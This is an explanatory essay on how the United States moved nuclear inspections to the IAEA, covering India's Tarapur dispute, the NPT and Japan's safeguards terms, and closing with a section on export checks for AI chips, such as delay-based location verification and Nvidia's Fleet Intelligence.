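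A promise to consult fell well short of a decision to transfer inspections to the IAEA. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, later described a move away from bilateral safeguards that began when the IAEA was founded. This summary omits the six years between the agency's founding in 1957 and the first transfer. The IAEA had no general rules to apply until 1961, which explains much of the delay but not all.

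Cleveland acknowledged to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that, until the review that produced the Smyth report, the government "did not put a whole lot of push" behind involving the IAEA in its bilateral agreements. Officials had tended to assume that either everything had to go through the agency or everything had to stay bilateral, and the agency was too new to take on everything.

The original design for the IAEA had also failed. The founders expected the agency to act as a broker for nuclear fuel and to apply safeguards to the fuel it supplied. The Smyth committee explained that this depended on forecasts that demand for nuclear fuel would soon be widespread and that uranium would stay scarce enough to control. But nuclear power arrived more slowly than expected, and prospectors found large new uranium deposits. In its first five years the IAEA approved requests for reactor fuel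 from only six countries. The agency would have little to inspect unless countries placed the fuel and reactors they were trading with each other under its safeguards.

The early plan explains why transferring inspections to the IAEA was an option, but not why the United States began to pursue it seriously in 1962.

### Why suppliers wanted one standard

Suppliers also had a commercial reason to want international safeguards, because a buyer who disliked inspections could look for a seller who required fewer. If this concern motivated the handover, we would expect suppliers to have tried to agree on terms among themselves, and Washington to have pressed the others to use the IAEA too. Both happened, though in an unexpected order.

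By 1957, safeguards had become a bargaining point in the uranium trade. That spring, France offered to accept Canadian controls on natural uranium if Canada charged less than the going price for uranium without controls. Canada refused. South Africa opposed safeguards on its own natural uranium exports, and in September American officials were discussing how to approach the country about the issue.

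Over the next two years the United States tried to get the Western suppliers to agree on a common position. The governments exchanged papers and met in 1958, then held the five-power talks in London in early 1959. The main obstacle was disagreement about how intrusive safeguards should be, which the suppliers' positions in the market help to explain. Canada and South Africa had uranium to sell, and Britain hoped to export reactors that burned natural uranium, which a customer could buy from several places or mine at home. The United States sold enriched fuel, which few others could offer, so it had less to lose by asking for strict terms. France, which might undercut all of them, was not at the London talks.

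The suppliers eventually agreed on a position that allowed for international opinion. Recipients who did not attend these meetings still influenced them indirectly, because it was pointless to agree on safeguards that customers would refuse. But the suppliers got their first common standard only in 1961, from the IAEA's rules. Without those rules, the United States would have had nothing definite to transfer its inspections to.

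Commercial pressure to drop safeguards continued even under common rules. In 1962 the Smyth committee reported that the world could produce more uranium than its military and civil programmes were likely to need. Some producers felt that safeguards hurt their sales. The committee thought they were mistaken, but it still saw "a real possibility" that some producer governments would drop safeguards if a customer refused to buy with them. It warned that enough such sales could break down the system within a few years.

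None of this required the United States to give up its own inspectors. The Smyth committee itself said that a worldwide system could work either through bilateral agreements with terms equivalent to the IAEA's or by having the IAEA apply its own safeguards to those agreements.

Cole pointed out that a supplier could announce that it required safeguards and then assure the buyer that they would be nominal. Written rules cannot prevent this if each seller decides how strictly to inspect. If a third party does the inspecting, the seller can no longer offer lax inspections as part of the sale. Cole had run the IAEA, which stood to gain the work, so his enthusiasm needs discounting, but his argument is sound.

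The fear of losing sales helps explain why Washington wanted uniform rules, but it is a weaker explanation for the transfers of inspections to the IAEA, because Washington made them without waiting for its competitors to commit themselves. By April 1965 it had concluded twelve transfers, while Seaborg could report only recent discussions about whether other suppliers might adopt the same policy "wherever practicable". He was confident that American reactors and fuel were attractive enough to sell with safeguards attached.

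The United States also had a financial motive, though nobody at the hearing treated it as the main one. Toll said the IAEA would probably pay for its own inspections, whereas the United States paid for its bilateral ones. Cole agreed that this would be an advantage, but could not remember whether the agency had settled the question before he left. The Smyth committee also mentioned the burden of running a bilateral system.

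### The Smyth committee and an agency short of work

Cleveland appointed the Smyth committee in the autumn of 1961 as part of a wider review of the international organisations the United States belonged to. Smyth was a physicist and a former member of the US Atomic Energy Commission. The other members included Philip Sporn, who had run a large electricity company, and Edward Trapnell, a former assistant to the IAEA's head. Two serving officials, Leland Haworth of the Commission and Richard Gardner of the State Department, helped write the report but did not sign it, because their departments would have to respond to its recommendations.

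The committee thought well of the IAEA's staff but found that the agency's work on nuclear power and safeguards had been mostly preparatory. Many member governments saw technical assistance, such as fellowships and laboratory equipment, as the agency's main purpose. The committee disagreed, and said that if assistance were the agency's only justification, perhaps other organisations should take it over and the agency should close.

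The committee thought the IAEA could develop the ability to carry out its special tasks only by taking part in a wide range of nuclear work. One way to arrange this was to move existing bilateral activities to the agency, which the committee recommended doing "wherever practical". The committee expected significant numbers of nuclear power stations abroad within a decade, which would make diversion to weapons much easier, and it wanted a competent international inspectorate before then. Haworth likewise told Congress that if a safeguards system was not in place from the beginning, nobody would be able to establish one later.

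This explanation fits the timing better than the others. Cleveland dated the stronger American push to the review. By 2 August 1962, less than eleven weeks after the committee reported, the United States had sent the IAEA its ideas for a three-party arrangement covering Japan.

The committee was endorsing an existing plan, however. It understood that the United States already intended to propose that its partners move both their purchases and their safeguards to the IAEA when their agreements came up for extension. The report's main effect was to require officials to act on that intention. The committee also rejected the idea that the United States should support the agency merely because it existed, and said the IAEA had to do some things better than the alternatives. The purpose of giving a weak agency work was to build an inspectorate that Washington expected to need.

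### Persuasion or compulsion

From 1961 to 1963, officials in the Kennedy administration argued over whether to persuade recipients to accept IAEA inspections or to use more coercive means. The obvious coercive option was to withhold fuel and equipment from countries that refused.

Those who testified in August 1962 had already staked out different positions in public:

- Haworth, speaking for the US Atomic Energy Commission, wanted more emphasis on governments placing their bilateral trade under IAEA safeguards voluntarily.
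- Smyth wanted the State Department and the Commission to look at American relations with each country and judge whether a transfer was practical there.
- Cleveland also favoured going country by country, but he denied that Washington would leave the choice to the recipient. The United States could attach whatever conditions it liked to its help, and the recipient could go elsewhere.
- Cole, now a private citizen, opposed any exceptions, because a country that was refused one would resent those that got one. But he relied on money to bring governments round. He proposed a subsidy that would make reactor projects cheaper through Vienna.

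None of the officials proposed a flat refusal to supply. The strongest pressure for that came from Congress, in Senator Pastore's demands over Tarapur.

The question became urgent when the *New York Times* reported, on the morning of the August hearing, that India wanted an American nuclear power station. Chet Holifield, the Joint Committee's chairman, asked whether a purely bilateral agreement with a leading neutral country would be a blow to the IAEA. Cleveland replied that the talks had not yet reached safeguards. He did not know how India would respond, since it had opposed the IAEA's rules, but said it did not have unlimited alternatives. On 5 November the Commission told the Joint Committee that it had informed the Indians that the US government was still studying the IAEA's role, and that the talks were subject to whatever the government concluded. The Americans were therefore delaying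 part of the negotiation while they argued among themselves about that role.

The internal argument reached its decisive stage that winter. On 13 November Charles Thomas of the State Department sent his superior, Ragnar Rollefson, a memorandum on a proposed decision about safeguards policy. Smyth circulated his own memorandum the same month. Seaborg wrote to Secretary of State Dean Rusk on 21 December, and on 16 January 1963 Cleveland and Rollefson put the matter to Alexis Johnson, the department's deputy under secretary. The administration chose to rely generally on persuasion, because so many governments had doubts about IAEA safeguards that compulsion seemed unlikely to win them over.

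Most agreements ran for a limited period, and a recipient that wanted more fuel afterwards had to come back to Washington. The United States used this need to persuade recipients to accept IAEA safeguards, giving Israel and others only short extensions. In 1965, Thomas told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that the settled policy was to let recipients buy either directly from the United States or through the IAEA, but to transfer the safeguards to the IAEA in both cases. According to Seaborg, the transfer took place when an agreement expired or the parties amended it.

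Whether this counts as persuasion is partly subjective. Governments with several years left on their agreements could take their time, but those whose reactors would soon need fuel were under real pressure, even if nobody threatened them.

### The change in Soviet policy

The change in Soviet policy does not seem to have caused the handover, because American officials did not wait for it. The Soviet Union had opposed the early safeguards rules and began to support IAEA safeguards around 1963, but Washington had sent the IAEA its ideas for the Japanese transfer by August 1962. Nor did American officials need Soviet votes or acquiescence, since the transfer used rules that the Board had adopted in 1961 despite many negative votes, and a majority was enough.

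The Soviet change made it easier for the IAEA to extend its 1961 rules to large power stations, without which transfers would have meant little in the long run. In 1962 both Smyth and Haworth told Congress that the obstacles were more political than technical. Smyth expected the same kind of trouble that had accompanied the first set of rules, but the Board adopted the extension in February 1964 with no votes against and unanimously approved INFCIRC/66 a year later.

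These votes are only indirect evidence of Moscow's position, because the Board had more than twenty members and the neutral countries had objected to the early rules too. But Smyth told Congress in 1965 that East and West both strongly supported international safeguards. Yet when the Joint Committee's director asked how many inspections the IAEA had carried out behind the Iron Curtain, Smyth said there had been none.

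### The transfers that followed

In the nineteen months after Japan's transfer agreement of September 1963, the United States concluded eleven more. On 29 April 1965 Seaborg gave the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy a list of twenty partners that had agreed to IAEA safeguards on what they received from the United States. They had reached different stages:

| Position on 29 April 1965 | Countries | Number |
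|---|---|---|
| Transfer agreement concluded | Argentina, Austria, Republic of China (Taiwan), Greece, Iran, Japan, Norway, Philippines, Portugal, South Africa, Thailand, South Vietnam | 12 |
| American supplies received through IAEA projects, with IAEA safeguards attached | Congo, Finland, Mexico, Pakistan, Yugoslavia | 5 |
| Agreed to IAEA safeguards, transfer not yet concluded | Brazil, India, Israel | 3 |

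The United States had 39 civil nuclear agreements in force at the end of 1964, so a dozen transfers was a good start but well short of a general handover. Some of the 39 were with partners, such as Canada and Britain, that had no American inspectors to replace.

South Africa's presence on the list shows that a government's view of safeguards could depend on whether it was buying or selling. It had resisted safeguards on the uranium it sold but accepted IAEA inspection of what it bought from the United States.

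Washington's clearest concession was to let recipients keep buying fuel directly from the United States. In May 1962 the Smyth committee endorsed a policy of moving supply and safeguards to the IAEA together. By August Cleveland was describing their separation to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy as "doctrinal progress". He said the IAEA did not need to be a bank, or perhaps even a channel for fuel, in order to inspect. Haworth explained that many countries preferred to buy directly, and that it mattered more for IAEA safeguards to apply widely than for the agency to supply the fuel. His testimony mentions both the recipients' preference and the change in American terms, which is better evidence that recipients influenced the policy than anything in the record about dislike of American inspectors. Israel later used the concession to keep its American fuel supply while accepting IAEA inspectors.

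The United States also tried to answer the sovereignty objection by example. It had opened four of its own small reactors to IAEA inspectors by the time of the 1962 hearing, and in 1964 it added the much larger Yankee power station. This gave the inspectors practice, but Smyth told Congress in 1965 that it was also meant to demonstrate the American belief that safeguards were "not an intrusion on national sovereignty". The administration would have had less need to demonstrate this if it had intended simply to compel recipients to accept inspections.

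Other concessions applied to one country. Smyth's phrase "wherever practical" and Cleveland's expectation of a different formula for each partner allowed for special terms, and India made the most use of this in its negotiations over Tarapur.

### Direction, pace and terms

The United States would very likely have moved towards the IAEA even if no recipient had ever complained about American inspectors. The 1956 clause would still have been in the agreements. Washington would still have wanted uniform safeguards in a market where uranium was plentiful, and an experienced inspectorate before large power stations spread. The early plan and the interest in a common standard set the direction of American policy, and the Smyth review best explains why that policy became active in 1962.

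The officials who drafted the 1956 clause may have expected foreign governments to dislike permanent American inspection, and offered them a way out in advance. Seaborg's description of an international system as more "objective" is compatible with this. The later testimony does not settle the question, but drafting papers from 1955 and 1956 could if they mention such fears.

The effect on pace is easier to see. Contrary to the common account, resistance to the IAEA slowed the handover at several stages. The Board took nearly three years to agree on its first rules, with India and the Soviet bloc among the critics. The administration later spent two years arguing about whether to persuade or compel recipients to accept IAEA inspectors, and it needed short extensions. Neither would have been necessary if recipients had been eager for those inspectors. The Soviet change of position removed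 one source of delay.

Objections also shaped what the IAEA would do once it took over. Ozga traces the agency's safeguards back to the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 that an international authority should own and manage the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry. Its drafters had rejected as too weak a system in which states kept their own plants and inspectors looked for diversion of nuclear material. Governments that wanted to protect their political and economic independence later settled for a system of that kind. The Smyth committee wrote that the political acceptability of any scheme for controlling nuclear weapons seemed to be "inversely proportional to its effectiveness".

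Recipients had influence, mostly over how strong the safeguards would be and what a country could keep when it accepted them. They gained the right to keep buying from Washington, and rules light enough for most governments to accept. Refusing inspection altogether was harder, because a country that wanted American fuel after its agreement expired had to accept inspectors from somewhere.

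## Whether international inspectors met the objections

Replacing US inspectors with IAEA inspectors met much of the sovereignty objection. A government could refuse a particular inspector, and Japan later obtained limits on where inspectors went and how often. But the objection that inspections were discriminatory remained, and it became part of India's case against the NPT. The United States also kept control of its fuel supplies, and from 1978 it used that control to demand inspections far beyond the plants it had supplied.

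### Protections for the host government

Under the IAEA's rules for inspectors, which took effect in June 1961, a government could turn down an inspector the agency proposed. If repeated refusals threatened to impede inspections, the Director General could take the matter to the Board. The IAEA had to give at least a week's notice of an inspection, naming the inspectors and the plants and materials they would check. The notice could be as short as 24 hours if the inspection was into an unusual incident. Officials of the host state accompanied the inspectors.

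India gained some of these protections when the IAEA took over inspections at Tarapur in 1971. The 1963 agreement had required the United States to consult India about its inspectors, but it gave India no veto over them and had no confidentiality clause. The IAEA's transfer agreement applied the agency's rules on refusing inspectors. It also barred the agency from sharing information about Indian plants without India's consent, except with its Board and with staff who needed it.

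However, the transfer agreement left out the paragraph that required a week's notice. India's later agreement with the IAEA limited the same protection. According to the *Official Text of India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement Part II* (2008), the agency can skip the notice at a major plant that it has a right to enter at any time, if effective safeguards require this.

Japan obtained much more detailed limits in the safeguards agreement it signed as an NPT member, printed in the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement of 4 March 1977 Between Japan* (1978). Many of them come from a model the IAEA drew up in the early 1970s for all NPT members without nuclear weapons. The table compares Japan's terms with those for American inspectors at Tarapur, which were typical of American power agreements.

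| Term | American inspection of Tarapur (1963) | IAEA inspection in Japan (1977) |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of inspectors | United States, after consulting India | IAEA, with Japan's consent |
| Routine access | Tarapur, plants handling its material, and other relevant places, data and people | Agreed points in each plant, and records |
| Frequency | The minimum needed for effective verification | The minimum needed, up to a yearly ceiling |
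| Notice | None specified | 24 hours or a week, with some unannounced visits |
| Commercial secrets | No clause | IAEA must protect them |
| Escorts from the host state | Allowed | Allowed |
| Coverage | One power station and its material | All nuclear material in peaceful use |

The IAEA had to tell Japan each proposed inspector's nationality and qualifications. Japan had thirty days to respond and could withdraw its acceptance later. These rules directly addressed governments' fear of spies from hostile countries. They did less to address Israel's earlier worry that repeated refusals would look like evasion, because the Board could still examine such refusals.

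The yearly ceilings depended on the type of plant and how much material it handled. The agreement measured the material in effective kilograms, a unit that gives more weight to material that is easier to use in a bomb. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram. For uranium enriched to at least 1 per cent, the number of effective kilograms is the weight in kilograms multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so a tonne of uranium enriched to 3 per cent counts as only 0.9 effective kilograms.

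A plant with no more than five effective kilograms could receive one routine inspection a year. For larger plants, the agreement limited the number of inspector-days, each meaning up to eight hours of access for one inspector:

- A reactor or a sealed store could receive up to 50 inspector-days a year.
- A plant handling plutonium, or uranium enriched above 5 per cent, had a ceiling of 30 times the square root of its effective kilograms. The ceiling was never below 450 days. A plant with 400 kilograms of plutonium could therefore receive 600.
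- Other plants, such as a factory making fuel from low-enriched uranium, had a ceiling of 100 days plus 0.4 days for each effective kilogram.

Several clauses protected commercial secrets. Japan could insist that the IAEA study sensitive designs in Japan without taking copies away. It could also ask the agency to draw a boundary around a secret process and account for the material entering and leaving it, which would reduce the need to watch the process itself.

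The agreement also gave Japan's safeguards a formal role. Japan kept accounts of its nuclear material and sent its own inspectors to check them. The IAEA verified their findings with independent measurements and had to consider how well the Japanese system worked. The 1963 agreement with India did not require the Americans to rely on Indian inspectors.

These terms were lighter only in some respects. In practice American inspectors had usually given about three weeks' notice, while the IAEA could give a day's or, for some inspections, none. Routine inspections were confined to agreed points, but the IAEA could seek wider access if Japan's explanations left it unable to do its job.

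Japan also accepted inspection of far more plants than American safeguards had covered. The 1977 agreement applied to nuclear material of any origin, including uranium that Japan might itself mine and process into fuel. A government that disliked American officials or feared for its trade secrets had good reason to prefer these terms, but one that wanted no outsider to have a right of entry was worse off.

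### India's refusal of the NPT

The NPT opened for signature in July 1968. It requires members without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities, but exempts members that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India had complained since the 1950s that inspections applied only to countries that needed help. Under the NPT, they would apply to a member without nuclear weapons even if it had built every plant itself.

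India had helped to propose a different kind of treaty. IDSA's *NPT@50*, a study of Indian government papers by a defence research institute in New Delhi, describes a joint memorandum in which eight countries set out five principles for the negotiations. Three of the principles were that the treaty should have no loopholes, balance the duties of nuclear and non-nuclear states, and be a step towards disarmament. The UN General Assembly accepted the principles in November 1965.

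India argued that the finished treaty broke them. It gave these reasons for its refusal:

- The treaty did not stop countries with nuclear weapons from building more, and set no deadline for giving them up.
- Safeguards did not apply to everyone.
- Only countries without nuclear weapons lost the right to develop peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States offered to sell them the service commercially, which India's representative called "atomic apartheid".

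India also wanted a credible promise of protection against nuclear attack, but the nuclear powers would offer one only to countries that signed the treaty. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 12 June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with India among the 21 countries that abstained.

Indian officials were more calculating in private. On 11 April 1968 M. A. Husain, who had represented India in the negotiations, wrote a note on how to present the refusal the government had already decided on. He advised against proposing amendments, since that might imply that India would sign an improved text. He also advised against dwelling on China's bomb, because the great powers might respond by offering more security guarantees, and Indians who wanted a bomb might gain support. A week later, a committee of senior officials suggested that India vote for better disarmament clauses but say that they did not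 go far enough. The final instructions, drafted on 20 April, referred to keeping India's options open.

IDSA concludes that India used idealistic language to disguise its national interest. The notes show that the government was not waiting for better terms, but they do not show that its complaint about inspections was insincere. Husain doubted two of India's other arguments. He thought it hard to justify including disarmament measures in a treaty about the spread of weapons, and he called the distinction between peaceful and military explosives "scientifically untenable". In IDSA's account, neither he nor the other officials doubted that the safeguards were unequal. The committee wanted to keep making that complaint, but quietly enough not to embarrass the Soviet Union.

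India's complaint about discrimination was accurate, and it was also useful to a government that wanted to be able to build a bomb. China had tested a bomb in 1964, so the treaty recognised it as a nuclear-weapon state and would not require it to admit inspectors. India would have had to give up the option of building a bomb and open its plants to inspection.

### The American and British offers

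Countries that were willing to give up nuclear weapons had a more practical complaint. Inspections took up a company's time and might expose its methods, which could put Japanese and West German firms at a disadvantage against American and British ones. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to let the IAEA inspect all American nuclear activities except those with direct national-security significance. Britain made a similar offer a few days later. The British agreement took effect in 1978 and the American one in 1980.

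The United States would give the IAEA a list of eligible plants, and the agency would choose which to inspect. This could reduce the commercial disadvantage, because an American fuel company might face the same inspectors as its Japanese competitor. But the United States could take a plant off the list, and the IAEA had little reason to spend a limited budget on many American inspections.

Critics had good reason to call the offers symbolic. Inspectors in Japan were checking that the country was not making a bomb. Inspections of civil plants in the United States could not serve that purpose, because the country was openly making bombs at plants its offer left out.

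### Japan's demand for equality

The American and British offers did not satisfy Japan either. In 1969, more than a year after them, Japan argued that inspections should treat countries with and without nuclear weapons equally. The Japan Times reports that the United States strongly resisted, and that Japan then asked for the same treatment as Euratom, whose members' own inspections would count as IAEA inspections. Japan was now seeking equality with other inspected countries rather than with the nuclear powers.

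Japan signed the NPT in 1970, but did not sign its safeguards agreement until March 1977. In a protocol to the agreement, the IAEA granted most of the second demand. It promised Japan treatment "not less favourable" than it gave to other states or "a group of States", which in practice meant Euratom. In return, Japan's own inspectorate had to be as independent and technically effective as theirs.

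The protocol set out how the two inspectorates would work together:

1. Japan planned its inspections in cooperation with the IAEA and told the agency in advance what its inspectors would check.
2. The IAEA used this information to decide which inspections to attend. Its inspectors and Japan's would then work at the same time.
3. Where possible, the IAEA's inspectors would do their job by observing the Japanese inspectors. The two sides would agree in advance on any other checks the IAEA needed to make.
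4. The IAEA could make further checks on the spot if they were essential and urgent, and it could not have foreseen the need.
5. Japan sent the IAEA its working papers from the joint inspections and reports on the rest.

Japanese officials had only been able to accompany American inspectors, but now Japanese inspectors often carried out the inspections while the IAEA watched. This raised Japan's status, but it also made the IAEA more dependent on the government it was checking. The IAEA's right to take its own measurements reduced that dependence but did not remove it.

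The promise of equal treatment covered only how the IAEA carried out safeguards. It did not require the United States to accept any, so Japan's original demand remained unmet.

### American conditions on Tarapur's fuel

India stayed outside the NPT but still needed American fuel for Tarapur. The 1971 transfer had suspended US inspection rights but left other US powers in place. After India's nuclear explosion in 1974, the United States obtained India's assurance that it would use American fuel only at Tarapur, and therefore not in an explosive device.

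The Carter administration wanted broader safeguards in India. According to a State Department memorandum from June 1977, the American ambassador, Robert Goheen, told Indian officials that a second nuclear explosion would in effect end nuclear cooperation. He asked that safeguards continue if the agreement ended early, and that India consider full-scope safeguards, meaning IAEA inspection of all its nuclear facilities, not just those using foreign supplies.

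The Indian officials replied that India had kept its agreement. V. Shankar, the prime minister's private secretary, asked why the United States did not accept India's assurances of peaceful use, and complained that Washington was still testing weapons. Jagat Mehta, the foreign secretary, reminded Goheen that India had rejected the NPT because it discriminated against some countries. India's foreign minister had separately asked whether the United States was adding new conditions to an existing contract. None of them objected to the IAEA's conduct at Tarapur.

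Congress then made the demand law in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which President Carter signed on 10 March 1978. After a two-year grace period, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licensed exports, had to refuse nuclear fuel to a country without nuclear weapons unless all the country's nuclear facilities were under safeguards. The president could override a refusal, and Congress could then block the override.

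India had a strong argument about the contract. The 1963 agreement promised fuel for Tarapur, and nothing in it required India to open its other plants to inspectors. It made exports of equipment subject to American licensing laws, but the article on fuel had no such condition. Congress, however, was reacting to India's use of a Canadian reactor and American heavy water to make an explosive. At joint hearings of the U.S. Senate (1980), Senator John Glenn said that in 1970 the United States had warned India in writing not to use American materials in any nuclear explosive.

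The hearings concerned two applications to export about 38 tons of fuel. In May 1980 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission concluded that it could not approve them under the new law. Carter decided to approve them anyway. His officials argued that India had applied before the deadline and that the delays were Washington's fault. They also wanted good relations with India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and warned that the Soviet Union had offered to supply the fuel instead.

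The officials' other argument shows that India had some power over its supplier. India held that if the United States cut off supplies, India would no longer be bound by its own obligations. According to the State Department, India might then reprocess the used fuel, end the American veto over how it used the material, and remove Tarapur from IAEA safeguards, which no country had ever done with a safeguarded plant.

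Henry Rowen, a Stanford University professor, told the senators that this was blackmail. He said the used fuel contained more than 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, which India was holding as "a kind of hostage". He thought continued supply would only delay the problem, because the agreement ended in 1993 and the United States would have no rights left after that.

India's claim was stronger for some obligations than for others. Its commitment to use only American fuel at Tarapur and its consent to safeguards on the reactors depended on continued American deliveries, but its promise not to use American material for weapons did not. If the United States stopped selling fuel, India could fairly look for another supplier, but it would have a weaker case for using the existing plutonium in a bomb.

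The House of Representatives voted to block the exports, but the law required both chambers to disapprove, and the Senate narrowly let them go ahead. The Senate vote only postponed the end of American supplies. Under a compromise in 1982, France took over as the supplier and Tarapur remained under safeguards.

France later imposed the same condition. Business India (1993) reports that France joined the NPT in 1992 and pressed India to put all its plants under safeguards. India refused, and France did not want to continue supplying fuel after its contract ended in October 1993.

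### Whether the obligations outlived the agreement

The 1963 agreement expired on 25 October 1993, and the transfer agreement was due to end with it. This left unclear who, if anyone, still had rights over the used fuel. The Wisconsin Project's *Stopping the Indian Bomb*, written in the 1980s, reports India's view that it would then be legally free to use the plutonium in bombs. A 1993 press report reposted by Sikh Heritage Education quotes a spokesman for India's Atomic Energy Commission as saying that expiry would automatically end international safeguards and leave India free to reprocess the fuel. An American official replied that India would still have no legal ground for reprocessing.

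The text favoured India on inspections, since it did not provide for them to continue after the agreement expired. The United States had a better argument on weapons, because India had promised, without a time limit, that "no material" transferred to it would serve a military purpose. But the agreement did not say that this promise would outlast it either. Goheen's request in 1977 suggests that Washington already saw the need for a firmer commitment.

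India let the inspections continue. It exchanged letters with the IAEA in October and December 1993, and a new agreement took effect on 1 March 1994. The IAEA's *Agreement with the Government of India for the Application of Safeguards* (1994) covers the Tarapur material and later generations of plutonium made from it. The agreement has no fixed end date, and safeguards last until the material is released under its terms or both parties agree to stop. It also bans use of the material in "any nuclear explosive device", which ruled out the argument India had relied on in 1974, when it called its explosion peaceful.

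The 1994 agreement also moved closer to India's old position on equipment. It applied to a facility only while the facility contained or used safeguarded material, whereas the 1971 inventory had listed the two American reactors themselves. In August 1994, India proposed adding fuel that another country would supply for Tarapur, according to the IAEA (1994).

The United States was not a party to this agreement, which dealt with inspections and did not settle the dispute over American consent to reprocessing. India had allowed international inspectors to stay after American supplies ended, but still denied that the United States had a say in what India did with the fuel.

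### What each country gained

India eventually gained access to nuclear trade without joining the NPT or opening all its plants to inspectors. In 2005 President George W. Bush promised to seek full civil nuclear cooperation with India. *U.S. Nuclear Cooperation with India* (Kerr 2010) describes the changes that followed. Congress let the president waive parts of the export law, and India made a plan to separate its civil facilities from the rest. In 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which the United States had created in response to India's 1974 explosion, exempted India from some of its rules.

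The suppliers made an exception for India, which had tested weapons again in 1998, rather than agreeing to equal inspections for everyone. India could now keep its military plants closed to inspectors, much as the five recognised nuclear powers did. The inequality India had complained about remained, but it now burdened India less. Non-nuclear members of the NPT, such as Japan, still had to accept safeguards on everything.

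India continued to defend its sovereignty in the same terms. The preamble to its new IAEA agreement, reprinted in the *Full Text of the India-IAEA Safeguards Agreement* (2008), asserts a "sovereign and inalienable right" to nuclear research and development.

American officials also kept some access to recipients' plants. In 2010 the United States agreed to let India reprocess American-supplied fuel at two new plants under IAEA safeguards, which would check that India was not diverting the material. Harvey notes in *The U.S.-India Reprocessing Agreement and Its Implications* that only Japan and Euratom's members had previously received such consent in advance. In return, Kerr reports, India accepted procedures for American officials to inspect the plants' physical protection against threats such as theft.

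## Checks on exported AI chips, and who objects to them

The United States bars China from buying its most advanced AI chips, but it often loses track of a chip after the first sale. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which data centres use to train and run AI models. The American company Nvidia designs the leading ones.

By December 2026 Nvidia was requiring some foreign customers to prove where their chips were. The US Commerce Department had made some exports depend on what data centres disclose about their customers, and Congress was considering a bill that would require a check on every AI data-centre chip sold abroad. China and American industry objected more loudly than the governments of other countries whose companies buy the chips.

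### Why the United States wants to track chips

Smuggling often begins with a legal sale. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes the usual route in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A shell company or distributor in Malaysia or another third country imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears. Shipments range from a handful of GPUs to as many as 10,000. The article also cites a Financial Times investigation that found Nvidia chips worth $1 billion secretly reached China in three months.

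Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. But at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 he said he believed that computers containing Nvidia chips were being smuggled, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). He blamed a complicated supply chain, and The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) quotes him tracing the problem to "our customers' customers' customer".

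A Chinese company can also rent American chips over the internet instead of importing them. Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026) records the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, citing reports of Chinese developers doing this in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. A check on location alone would miss this, because the chips are where the exporter said they would be.

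In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one powerful model, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. A Malaysian company could fairly ask why it must prove that it is not passing chips to China when the US government is willing to allow sales there. The best answer is that licences let the government choose which models are sold and to whom, which it cannot do when chips are smuggled.

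### How the checks work

There are four main kinds of check, and they ask different things of the country where the chips are.

| Check | Who performs it | What it shows | What the host state has to allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Usually the manufacturer | Which chip replied, and how far away it can be | Messages between the chip and an outside server |
| Company reports | Exporters and data centres | Stocks of chips, and sometimes customers and their owners | Disclosure of business records to an American company or agency |
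| Manufacturer's visit | The manufacturer's staff | Whether the chips are on site that day | A private visit, with the customer's consent |
| Government visit | US Commerce Department | Whether the chips are on site that day | Foreign officials working on its territory |

#### Location from delay

Location verification relies on the time a chip takes to answer a message from a "landmark", a trusted server in a known place:

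1. The server sends the chip a new, unpredictable message, so that nobody can prepare the reply in advance.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key built into the hardware, which proves which chip is answering.
3. The server times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be.

If the round trip takes *t* milliseconds and the signal covers *v* kilometres per millisecond, the chip is at most *vt*/2 kilometres away.

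Suppose an exporter has sent a chip to a data centre in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark server is in nearby Singapore. The signed reply comes back after 8 milliseconds. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so the signal can have gone at most 800 kilometres each way. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, in southern China, because Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, the chip could be at most 1,200 kilometres away.

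The result rules out China but does not show that the chip is in Johor, because parts of Indonesia are also within 800 kilometres of Singapore. Near a Chinese border, the method would need closer servers and more precise timing, since 100 kilometres adds only one millisecond to the round trip.

A slow reply proves much less. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply could be up to 4,000 kilometres away, or it could be in Johor on a congested network. The server can repeat the test and keep the fastest result.

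Leaving a computer in Johor to forward the messages to a chip in Shenzhen would not help a smuggler, because the reply would still have to travel from China. To defeat the test, the smuggler would have to copy the secret key out of the chip or tamper with the system in some other way.

GPS would be a poor substitute, because its signals do not get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake. Timing also reveals nothing about the data a chip is processing. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the method would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Updating the chips' built-in software might cost less than $1 million.

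Nvidia already has a system of this kind, called Fleet Intelligence. It combines communication delays with other data from the servers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia made the system compulsory outside the United States for "neoclouds", cloud companies that specialise in renting out GPUs.

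Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs. The customer has to install it, so it works best with customers who intend to comply. A smuggler could stop the reports, and Nvidia would then know that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone.

#### Visits

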